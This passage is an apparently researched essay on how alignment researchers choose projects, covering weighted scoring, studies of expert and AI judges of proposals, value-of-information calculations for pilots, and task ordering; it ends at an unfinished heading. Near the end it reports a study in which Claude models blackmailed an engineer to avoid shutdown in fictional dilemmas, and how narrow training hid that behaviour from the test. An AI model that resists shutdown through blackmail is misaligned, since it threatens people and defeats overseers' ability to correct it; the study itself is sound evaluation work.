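His argument does support scoring for smaller questions that are answered within months, such as whether a fellowship project will finish. The fellowship could rate each project on whether the data are ready and how much time the mentor has, then record which ones finish. After a few rounds it would know which criteria predict finishing, and a crude total of those ratings would probably predict it well enough, though it wouldn't show which projects were worth finishing.

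### Repairing a score

Swing weights take the range of ratings into account. Across the researcher's three directions, importance runs from 3 to 5, tractability from 2 to 4, and neglectedness from 1 to 4. She imagines a direction with the lowest of these ratings on all three criteria and asks which rating she would most like to raise to the top of its range. Suppose she picks importance and gives that change 100 points, then gives 60 points to raising neglectedness and 40 to raising tractability. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 50% for importance, 30% for neglectedness and 20% for tractability.

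To use these weights, she converts each rating to its position between the worst and best ratings. Interpretability has the best importance and tractability but the worst neglectedness, so it scores 70 out of 100. Multi-agent safety scores 50 and scalable oversight scores 45. The exercise also makes it much simpler to choose between interpretability and multi-agent safety. They have the same tractability, so she only has to decide whether a rise from 3 to 5 in importance is worth more to her than a rise from 1 to 4 in neglectedness.

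She can check her answer with a direct trade. Her weights imply that one point of importance is worth two and a half points of neglectedness. If she wouldn't give up a point of importance to gain three points of neglectedness, she doesn't believe her weights and should revise them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend cross-checks like this because swing weighting reduces the range error without removing it. They advise against asking people directly how important a criterion is.

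Monat disagrees with that last piece of advice. He thinks people have settled priorities and don't like to change them for each new shortlist, so he would adjust the scale instead. For one researcher with three options, swing weighting is easy and probably better. Monat's approach suits a survey in which hundreds of people rate a long list, if the rubric defines each rating. Defining a 5 as ten times as much good as a 4 would also remove most of the trouble with ordinal scales, though raters would find the questions harder to answer.

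Whichever method she uses, the researcher should vary the weights and see when the answer changes. On her original 1-to-5 ratings, she gave importance 50% of the weight, but interpretability and multi-agent safety tie when it has about 43% and the other two criteria share the rest equally. If she can't explain why 50% is right and 40% is wrong, the score hasn't settled the question. She can also test the result by merging two overlapping criteria or leaving out one rater at a time. If the winner changes under assumptions she finds equally reasonable, she should treat the options as tied and choose on other grounds, such as which would be easier to leave.

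## Can experts or AI models tell in advance which project is better?

A researcher who doesn't trust her own ratings can ask other people for theirs. If two experts mean the same thing by "better" but disagree about which project is better, at least one of them is wrong. They may also both be wrong when they agree, because they may have read the same papers and share the same blind spots. Most studies measure agreement, which only requires a second opinion. Measuring accuracy requires carrying out the projects to see what happens.

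### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran the closest test of this in alignment research. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 short proposals for safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had never tried. Most of the questions came from 93 real proposals for Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the choices resembled those that mentors face.

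Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time alignment researcher's). Four people rated each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Baig and colleagues then measured how often each rater's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of each rater in the other pair. The other pair had not heard the discussion, so partners couldn't raise the agreement rate just by persuading each other. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

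| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Across all confidence levels, discussion didn't help. Only the judgements made with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better than chance, and they made up about 18% of the comparisons.

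Baig and colleagues attribute the rise from 53% to 68% to discussion and confidence together, but how much discussion contributed is uncertain. Strong-confidence judgements already agreed 59% of the time before discussion, and with only 60 or 70 comparisons in each group, chance could easily produce the remaining nine-point gap. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than pool two opinions, but that figure comes from the same small sample.

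Safety researchers may have better judgement than these results suggest. One model wrote all the proposals, several rounds of filtering had removed the weaker ones, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Careful people will often disagree about proposals so similar in quality. The raters also worked fast. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

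### Where the 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues also put expert performance on their finished test at 77%, measured on 92 pairs of proposals. The two proposals in a pair could come from different questions. To include a pair, they required one researcher to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and to score them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. These criteria left 166 pairs, and a limit of ten pairs per proposal cut them to 92.

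To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen rater in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, the result matched the correct answer 77% of the time. For 50 of the proposal pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those was 83%.

So the 77% agreement rate describes easy cases. A mentor choosing between two proposals that look about equally good should expect a colleague to agree closer to 53% of the time. Two researchers also supplied most of the 92 answers, one giving 38 and the other 27. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and agreement falls to about 70% when those pairs are excluded.

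Even on the easy pairs, the 77% doesn't measure accuracy. If all ten researchers overrated proposals about monitoring, for example, the test would count their shared mistake as correct.

### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the share for each cause is rough.

| Main cause | Share |
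|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which clearer writing, slower reading and a literature search might remove. A rubric that made everyone use the same fixed weights could remove many of the disputes about importance, tractability and novelty, but the raters could then agree on the wrong project.

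Disputes about facts are harder to settle by talking. If one researcher expects a technique to work on new kinds of model and another doesn't, they need an experiment. Some disputes over values also survived discussion. One researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) leave detectable traces. She considered it a simple first step that others could build on, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

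### Conference and grant reviewers

Reviewers in other fields disagree too. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. In 2014, the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

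The committees agreed mostly about which papers to reject. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted a share p of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 35% at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%. They disagreed only about a third less often than that.

The committees agreed even less when choosing only the very best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for special attention at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. An author who saw only one set of reviews would have taken the unanimity as strong evidence about the paper.

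Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of each score was personal opinion. They treated reviewer j's score for paper i as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where f is the part of the score that reviewers share, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed b, the variance of f was 1.28 and the variance of e was 1.27. About half the variation in a typical score was therefore opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

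If each committee's three reviewers had formed their opinions independently, averaging their scores would have cancelled much of e, and the two committees' averages should have had a correlation of about 0.75 (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3)). The actual correlation was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and influenced one another. That would make them agree more without making them more accurate.

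Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, which is closer to choosing a research project than judging finished work is. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites studies of two national funders that measured the reliability of average scores on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (perfect). Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and from 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

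Funders can't easily fix this by finding better reviewers. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the strongest ones, and more expert reviewers did no better. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because reviewers who rarely give top scores will seldom give them to the same application. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects on disagreement from factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another.

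More agreement among reviewers isn't always better. *Registered report protocol* points out that reviewers with different expertise may notice different things about the same application. Cortes and Lawrence add that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones, since a mistake that everyone makes could shut out the same kind of work everywhere.

### Do high scores lead to good results?

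Grant review scores predict later results somewhat, but not much near the cutoff, where funders have to choose. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 medical research grants from the NIH. Projects that scored one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations and led to 14% fewer patents. But a reanalysis found that the scores predicted results only within the top 2%. Among grants in the top 20%, the better-scored of two projects was the more successful one roughly 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The NIH's funding cutoff usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%. Even the pattern in the top 2% may be misleading, because famous scientists may get both better scores and more citations for being famous.

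Cortes and Lawrence found something similar when they counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. The reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting excellent ones. Citations are a flawed measure of value, but if alignment reviewers are similar, a funder can trust them more to remove weak proposals than to rank the strong ones.

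*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well people judge an idea before anyone has tried it, whereas those NeurIPS reviewers were judging finished papers. The study used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts first scored the written ideas. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and writing it up. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. A group of 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from then scored the finished projects.

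| Source of ideas | Average overall score before | Average overall score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Human | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

Reviewers' scores for the ideas had almost no relationship to the scores for the finished projects. A committee choosing on the original scores would also have favored the AI ideas, which at first scored significantly higher than the human ones. After the projects were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell much more and ended slightly lower, though that final gap could be due to chance.

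The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they had only the idea, reviewers often wrote that it would be exciting if the method worked. Once they had results, they could see that some methods barely improved on simpler ones, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison. Alignment researchers who rate a direction by how much good it would do if it succeeded are judging it the way the reviewers judged ideas before seeing results.

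However, the study had only 19 human ideas, so the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores are also opinions, so some of the mismatch comes from disagreement between reviewers. Only six of the ideas were about safety.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided the second problem by asking a question with a measurable answer. They took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which one had won on more benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers who knew the topics to judge 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

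The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). On average, an individual expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would each match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's toss counts towards the majority. The experts therefore agreed slightly more than coin tosses would, and that agreement didn't make them more accurate.

Forty-five pairs are too few to show that experts have no skill at this, and nine minutes is much less than a researcher would spend before committing months to a project. Wen and colleagues found that the best expert on each topic did better, getting 60% right overall, but they chose the best experts after seeing the answers.

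An alignment fellowship programme could collect better evidence on whether mentors can predict which projects will turn out well. Its mentors already rate proposals and its fellows carry some of them out, so it could have outside reviewers judge the results without seeing the original ratings. It would need to include a few projects that mentors had rated poorly, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the mentors were right to reject such projects.

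### AI models as judges

In the same study, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to make these predictions using 6,000 earlier pairs of methods, and let it search for related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, it was right on 64.4%, which was seven more pairs than the experts got right. It was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs that included an unpublished idea, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorized papers.

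Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won, which suggests it had not simply learned to pick the newer one. That strategy could work well if papers mostly report successes for the methods they propose. Ordinary models without the extra training scored close to 50%. Random guessing would have scored only 25%, because models had to choose the same method when the researchers swapped the order of the two. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models with this kind of training match or beat leading general models at the task.

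Judging safety proposals proved harder. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on their 92 pairs, and their average accuracy was about 52%. Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because if all 19 models were guessing independently, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60%. But some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. It improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, and later ones may do better.

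Some of the models' mistakes came from the order in which they saw the proposals. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the most affected model's stated probability changed by an average of 25 percentage points, while Fable 5's changed by about four. *Ideation Arena* (2026) found the same weakness in other AI judges. Ten of the 11 judges tested kept the same verdict after a swap between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers reduces this problem.

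Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of pairs written for different questions, but on only 31% of pairs written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs. There were only 18 such pairs, so the average gain was about three pairs per model.

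The models also seemed to value different qualities than the researchers did. They mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, but their importance ratings had little to do with the researchers' preferences. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel and less tractable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites similar findings that AI-written paper reviews focus more on technical correctness and less on novelty than experts do. Neither result settles who is right, since safety researchers may like novel ideas too much.

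Baig and colleagues conclude that models perform worse than human researchers. Someone in the discussion of *TASTE* objected that the people had talked to each other before giving their final scores and the models hadn't. The team replied that reasoning models can use their thinking time in place of a discussion, but agreed that it might be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Giving the models web access or having several of them debate might also change the result.

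The team had earlier tried a less formal test of human judges. In December 2025, they generated 40 proposals with a different AI system, picked the best two and entered them in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. The team took the 37th place partly as a sign that models can write good proposals, and partly as a sign that quick human review misses a lot.

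### What counts as a good idea?

Other tests of AI research taste use different measures of a good idea, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. *TastyBench* (2025) uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It reports that leading models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries, but suggests that the measure itself may be flawed. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which also relies on citations, describes training one model to judge which of two papers has had more impact, then using those judgements to train another to propose ideas.

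*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers later published. It treats this as a measure of the community's choices, not of quality, since a model might propose something valuable that nobody pursued. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the non-matching AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than non-matching human papers. So the models' proposals didn't differ from published work just because they were more adventurous.

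*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (Roytburg and Shi, 2026) tests whether models can suggest the experiments reported in existing safety papers. A model may do well by remembering the paper. One commenter suggested checking for this by giving a model only the title and author list and asking for every detail it could recall. Even without that problem, suggesting the next experiment in a project is a narrower skill than deciding whether the project was worth starting.

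An alignment researcher who takes advice from one of these models should find out which measure of success it was trained to predict. A model trained on benchmark results may help her choose between two ways of detecting deception, but its predictions won't show whether the benchmark resembles a dangerous system. A model trained on citations will favor work that other researchers quickly take up. Highly novel papers often gather citations slowly, so the model could learn to underrate them, and everyone who relied on it would make the same mistake.

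## When is it worth testing a direction before committing to it?

If experts and AI models can't reliably predict which project will turn out better, a researcher can test one for a few weeks. A pilot takes time she could have spent on the work itself, and she can use value-of-information reasoning to judge whether the result is likely to be worth that time.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two directions for the coming year. Direction A would certainly produce 10 units of value. Direction B has a 25% chance of producing 30 units and otherwise produces nothing. B is worth 7.5 units on average, so without more information she should choose A.

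The value of perfect information is how much better she would do, on average, if she knew the truth before choosing. If V(a, s) is the value of option a when the facts are s, then:

Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)]

E means the average over all the possibilities, and maxₐ means picking the best option. She picks after learning the facts in the first term and before learning them in the second. If she knew whether B would work, she would choose B 25% of the time and get 30, and choose A the other 75% of the time and get 10. That averages 15, so perfect information adds 5.

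She can also get the figure of 5 units by multiplying the 25% chance that A is the wrong choice by the 20 units she would lose if it were. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, explains that no further study of the decision could be worth more than this.

Real pilots are less reliable. The value of imperfect information, also called sample information, replaces the facts s with the pilot's result r:

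Value of imperfect information = E[maxₐ E(V(a, s) | r)] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)]

Suppose the pilot gives a positive result 80% of the time if B works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a true positive is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the chance of a false positive is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. A positive result therefore raises B's chance of working from 25% to 57% (0.20/0.35), which makes B worth 17.1, compared with 10 for A. After a negative result she stays with A. Her average with the pilot is 0.35 × 17.1 + 0.65 × 10 = 12.5, which is 2.5 more than she would get by choosing A without it.

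The table compares this pilot with one that gives a false positive 60% of the time.

| False positives | Chance of a positive result | Chance B works after a positive result | Value of B after a positive result | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 57% | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 65% | 31% | 9.2 | 0 |

A positive result from the second pilot is still evidence for B, but it is too weak to make B the better choice. She would choose A whatever happened, so she has no reason to run the pilot. With these payoffs, it becomes worthless once false positives pass about 53%. She could spot the same problem without the arithmetic by asking, as Sherburn does in his checklist, whether any result would change her mind.

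### What a pilot costs

According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), health economists consider a study worth running if the expected value of the information it will produce exceeds its cost. The best size for the study is the one that maximizes the difference between the two.

The main downside of a pilot for the researcher is the time it takes. Suppose both directions produce value in proportion to the months she spends on them, and the pilot itself produces nothing useful. A one-month pilot leaves her eleven months, so her expected total is 12.5 × 11/12, or about 11.5, which is better than the 10 she would expect without a pilot. The pilot isn't worthwhile if it takes more than 2.4 months, and even a perfect pilot wouldn't be worthwhile if it took more than four.

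Other people can use the result too. Jackson and colleagues multiply the value of information for one patient by the number of patients the decision will affect. A three-month pilot would leave the researcher with 9.4 instead of 10. But if she publishes the result and another researcher faces the same choice, that person gains 2.5 without having to run a pilot. A funder could reasonably pay for a pilot that no individual should run for her own benefit. The gain per reader will be smaller if B has room for only a few people.

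### Overconfidence

The calculation starts from her own estimate of the probability that B will work. If she wrongly puts it at 5%, a positive result from the good pilot raises it only to 17%. B then seems to be worth 5.2, so she would choose A even after a positive result, and she concludes that the pilot is worthless. The table shows how the pilot's apparent value changes with her estimate.

| Her estimate that B works | Her choice without a pilot | Apparent value of perfect information | Apparent value of the good pilot |
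|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | 1.0 | 0 |
| 25% | A | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 33% | Either | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | B | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | B | 2.0 | 0 |

The pilot seems most useful to a researcher when she can't decide between the two directions, and worthless when she feels sure about either one. A researcher who is confident but wrong will therefore skip the experiment that might have corrected her. If the true chance is 25%, a researcher who believes it is 5% gives up 2.5 units by skipping the pilot. One who believes it is 80% gives up 5 units, because she chooses B and gets 7.5 on average instead of 12.5.

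This makes the method least helpful to the people who most need it. A researcher can partly correct for this by asking for an estimate from a colleague who disagrees and calculating the pilot's value with that figure too. If the pilot looks worthless under one estimate and valuable under the other, running it could help settle the disagreement.

### Which part to do first

A researcher can also learn about a project by choosing which part to do first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018), a machine-learning researcher, considers projects whose parts must all succeed. He used to start with the easy parts and then reach a hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including most of the finished work. He now recommends starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time. A part that is likely to fail is informative because an early failure saves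 the time the remaining parts would have taken.

He gives two ways to work this out. One of his examples compares an easy task, which has a 90% chance of success and takes 30 minutes, with a hard task, which has a 40% chance and takes four hours. His first method compares the time a researcher can expect to save by stopping after a failure. The second compares failure rates. If failure is equally likely in any minute, a task that takes T minutes and succeeds with probability p has a failure rate of −ln(p)/T.

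| Task | Chance of success | Time | Expected time saved by doing it first | Failure rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 30 minutes | 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes | 0.0035 |
| Hard | 40% | 240 minutes | 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes | 0.0038 |

The first method has her do the easy task first, and the second has her do the hard one first. The methods give different answers because they make different assumptions about when she finds out that a task has failed. The first assumes that she finds out only at the end, so a failed attempt at the hard task always takes her the full four hours. The second assumes that she can find out at any point, so a failed attempt at the hard task lasts about 102 minutes on average, which is short enough to make it worth trying first.

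The choice hardly matters in this example, because the better order saves only six minutes under the first assumption and just over one minute under the second. In another of Steinhardt's examples, one task takes 12 hours with a 90% chance of success and another takes two hours with a 65% chance. Both methods strongly favor doing the shorter task first. If it fails, the longer task is unnecessary, which saves 4.2 hours on average, compared with 0.2 hours for the other order.

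Steinhardt presents the failure-rate method as a way to avoid comparing every possible order, about 3.6 million for ten tasks, but the first method doesn't require that comparison either. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews research on finding the lowest-cost order in which to test the parts of a system. If all the parts must work and their chances are independent, the best order runs from the lowest to the highest ratio of cost to chance of failing. This ratio is 300 (30/0.1) for the easy task and 400 (240/0.6) for the hard one, so the easy task goes first, as before. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), researchers in different fields discovered this rule independently three times between 1960 and 1969.

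So she can pick the method that fits her tasks. The first fits a training run that produces a score only when it finishes, while the second is better for a proof that could fail at any line.

If she needs only one of several approaches to work, she should divide the effort each one takes by its chance of *succeeding* and again start with the lowest. This would apply to two ways of detecting deception in a model if either would do. Ünlüyurt also notes that finding the best order is generally much harder when the chances aren't independent. In research, they often aren't. If one attempt to read a model's internals fails because the model doesn't represent the concept clearly, a second attempt will probably fail too.

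### Cheap tests of each part

Steinhardt estimates that putting a project's tasks in a good order makes research two or three times as efficient, but he thinks researchers can gain much more by testing every part with little effort before finishing any of them. He calls this de-risking. For example, a project might need a large dataset and a model trained on it. Preparing all the data could take weeks, so the researcher could first download a few thousand examples, read some of them, and check whether they have the properties she needs.

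She can also fake a difficult part of a project to test the rest. Suppose a scalable oversight project needs an AI system that finds mistakes in long computer programs, and a way of presenting those mistakes to human reviewers. She could plant the mistakes herself and give reviewers a perfect list of them. If the reviewers still approve bad programs, a better mistake-finder won't help. But this wouldn't be a useful first test if she already expects reviewers to do well and doubts that anyone can build the mistake-finder.

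Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for more than a year before he started working this way, and that he then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that he made other changes too. Finishing projects faster also doesn't mean choosing better ones, and his rule applies mostly after someone has decided what the project is for.

### How far to go from what is known

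A pilot can inform decisions about questions it didn't directly test. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) presents an economic model of this, in which a finding's value is how much it improves society's decisions, including those that depend on similar questions. An early draft gives the example of proteins. Proteins with similar chemical sequences tend to fold into similar shapes, so when biologists work out one protein's shape, they can make better guesses about the shapes of similar proteins.

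In the model, every question is a point on a line, and the answers vary along the line like a random walk. Someone who knows the answer at one point can guess the answers nearby, but the guesses get worse with distance. A guess with uncertainty u is worth 1 − u/q, where q is the uncertainty above which people do better to ignore the guess and take a safe option. Beyond the last known answer, uncertainty equals the distance from it, so q is also how far people can usefully extrapolate.

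A researcher then answers a new question at distance d beyond the last known one. If she stays very close, people could already guess most of the answers in between. If she goes very far, the gap contains many questions, but the guesses in the middle are poor. Adding up the value of all the guesses in the gap gives:

Value of the finding = d − d²/(6q), for d up to 4q

*A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) shows that the best new question is at a distance d = 3q from what people already know, where q is the farthest they can usefully extrapolate. At that distance, people can still make useful guesses about questions in the middle of the gap because they know the answers on both sides.

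That result leaves out the difficulty of finding the answer. Carnehl and Schneider assume that the search takes more effort when the researcher starts with a vaguer guess, and that it may fail. Under these assumptions, she works somewhat closer to the last known answer, between 2q and 3q away. She may also do better working between two known answers than beyond them. If research takes no effort, answering the question in the middle of a gap of length 6q is worth about 1.85q, compared with 1.5q for the best question beyond the known answers.

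Carnehl and Schneider find that questions more than 3q away can still be worth answering if later researchers fill the gap, provided that society is patient and research costs are neither very low nor very high. Gans stresses that the argument depends on those costs. In his two-period version, when research is free, people never gain by answering a question that far away first and filling the gap later.

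Nobody can measure q for alignment or place alignment questions on a line. But the researcher doesn't need to find the exact best distance, because anything from 2q to 4q gives at least 89% of the maximum value. A pilot is probably too close if it repeats a known result with a slightly different model, and probably too far if its setting is so unusual that nobody could apply the result elsewhere.

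The random walk also has no sudden jumps, so a small step never produces a completely different answer. AI models can change more abruptly. Anthropic's alignment tests, for example, became misleading with a single new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Invented probabilities

All these methods require the researcher to guess probabilities. Steinhardt describes the numbers in his examples as "completely made up" and sorts tasks into rough groups by their chance of success. He is better at estimating how long tasks will take, with an average error of about 30%, because he has practised by comparing his estimates with a daily log. A researcher can check a two-hour estimate the same afternoon, but she would need many directions and many years to check whether those she gave a 25% chance of success succeed a quarter of the time.

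She can partly avoid this problem by asking how far off her estimate would have to be to change her decision. If the good pilot takes one month, testing is worthwhile when B's chance of working is between about 16% and 54%. She only has to judge whether the chance falls in that range, not defend an estimate of 25%.

The pilot's error rates are harder to guess. Doctors can learn a medical test's false-positive rate by following patients until they have a firm diagnosis, but alignment researchers have no comparable record of which directions succeeded. Yet the pilot in the example goes from valuable to worthless as its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%, and few researchers could say with confidence which figure is closer for their own pilot.

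### Options nobody listed

Jackson and colleagues point out that the method compares a finite set of options and needs a probability for every uncertainty. When a health service chooses between two drugs, someone else has usually drawn up the list of options, but a researcher draws up her own and may leave out the best one. Suppose a third direction, C, is worth 20 for certain, but she hasn't thought of it. Even a positive result from the good pilot makes B worth only 17.1, so the pilot is useless once C is on the list. She would gain 10 by discovering C, twice as much as by learning everything about B. She could therefore gain more from an afternoon of asking colleagues what she has missed than from a month of testing.

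Pilots can also reveal new options, a benefit the formula leaves out. Lindsey's team couldn't have listed the possible results of its early work on the Assistant character in advance or assigned them probabilities, so the work's calculated value would have been close to zero. For open-ended exploration, a low calculated value is only weak evidence against running a pilot. The formula also covers only one decision, but a researcher who chooses repeatedly can reuse what she learns from a pilot in later decisions.

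### One failed version

A pilot usually tests one version of an idea. Steinhardt warns that after a failed experiment people tend to conclude that the idea doesn't work, when they may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. If a method has three steps with ten ways to do each, it has 1,000 versions. Testing the steps separately would take only 30 attempts, but often nothing works until all three are right.

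Suppose only one version in ten succeeds even if B is a good direction, and none succeeds if it isn't. A single failed attempt should lower the researcher's estimate that B is good only from 25% to 23%. The pilot is then worth just 0.5, because it will probably miss a good direction. She would learn far more by finding out why the attempt failed. She can drop the idea if the reason applies to every version, or fix her version if it applies only to that one. Steinhardt once spent months on a series of approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had enough data to see this within a couple of weeks.

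He therefore sees little value in publishing a failed experiment unless the researchers can explain the failure. Rzhetsky and colleagues argued for publishing more failures based on a model in which a failed experiment shows that two molecules aren't linked, so nobody needs to test that pair again. A failed attempt at a new training method is much less conclusive.

Anthropic's work on training Claude shows how much a test's result can depend on which version of a method is tried. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the assistant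 reasoned more about its values before declining to misbehave, the rate fell to about 3%. If they had stopped after the first result, they would have badly underestimated how much this kind of training could lower the rate in their tests.

### Pilots that don't carry over

The lower score was misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. They had mostly taught the model how to behave in one kind of dilemma. They point out that such training is also risky because it makes the test worse at detecting a problem that is still there.

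They compared it with training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These examples looked much less like the test, where the AI system itself faces the dilemma and can act, but they produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. The resulting model also did better in the wider audit. Someone who looked only at the final test scores would have rated the two approaches equally.

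The same thing happened with a released model. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training.

A test like this can have a high false-positive rate even if it measures today's model perfectly. Suppose B's method works on today's models in 80% of the cases where it would also work on future ones, and in 60% of the cases where it wouldn't. These are the same rates as for the useless pilot in the earlier example, so a pilot that shows with certainty whether the method works today would also be useless to the researcher. Running it more carefully or on more examples wouldn't help. She needs a test whose result depends more on whether the method will work on future models.

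Kutasov and colleagues now try to judge a training method by tests that differ from the training data. Suppose the researcher has such an audit, with an 80% true positive rate, a 20% false positive rate, and errors independent of the first test's. The audit alone is worth 2.5. Including the first test's result adds no value, because she should follow the audit whenever the two disagree. Teams often have many results from tests close to their training data and only a few from separate audits, so counting how many tests a method passes could easily lead them to the wrong choice.

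The audits are still tests of current models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also saw improvements when they used the methods on later models, but they have no systematic evidence about how the effects change as models become more capable. A researcher can get some of that evidence by repeating a pilot on several generations of models. If a method's advantage shrinks with each generation, she should be reluctant to commit a year to it, even if it works well today.

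## How long should a researcher explore before settling on a direction?

A pilot informs one decision, but researchers choose projects repeatedly. Each project produces results and also gives the researcher a better idea of how promising its direction is. If she settles on a direction too early, she may never discover a better one, but if she keeps trying new ones, she never stays long enough to use what she has learned. The multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical version of this trade-off.

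### Two bandit rules

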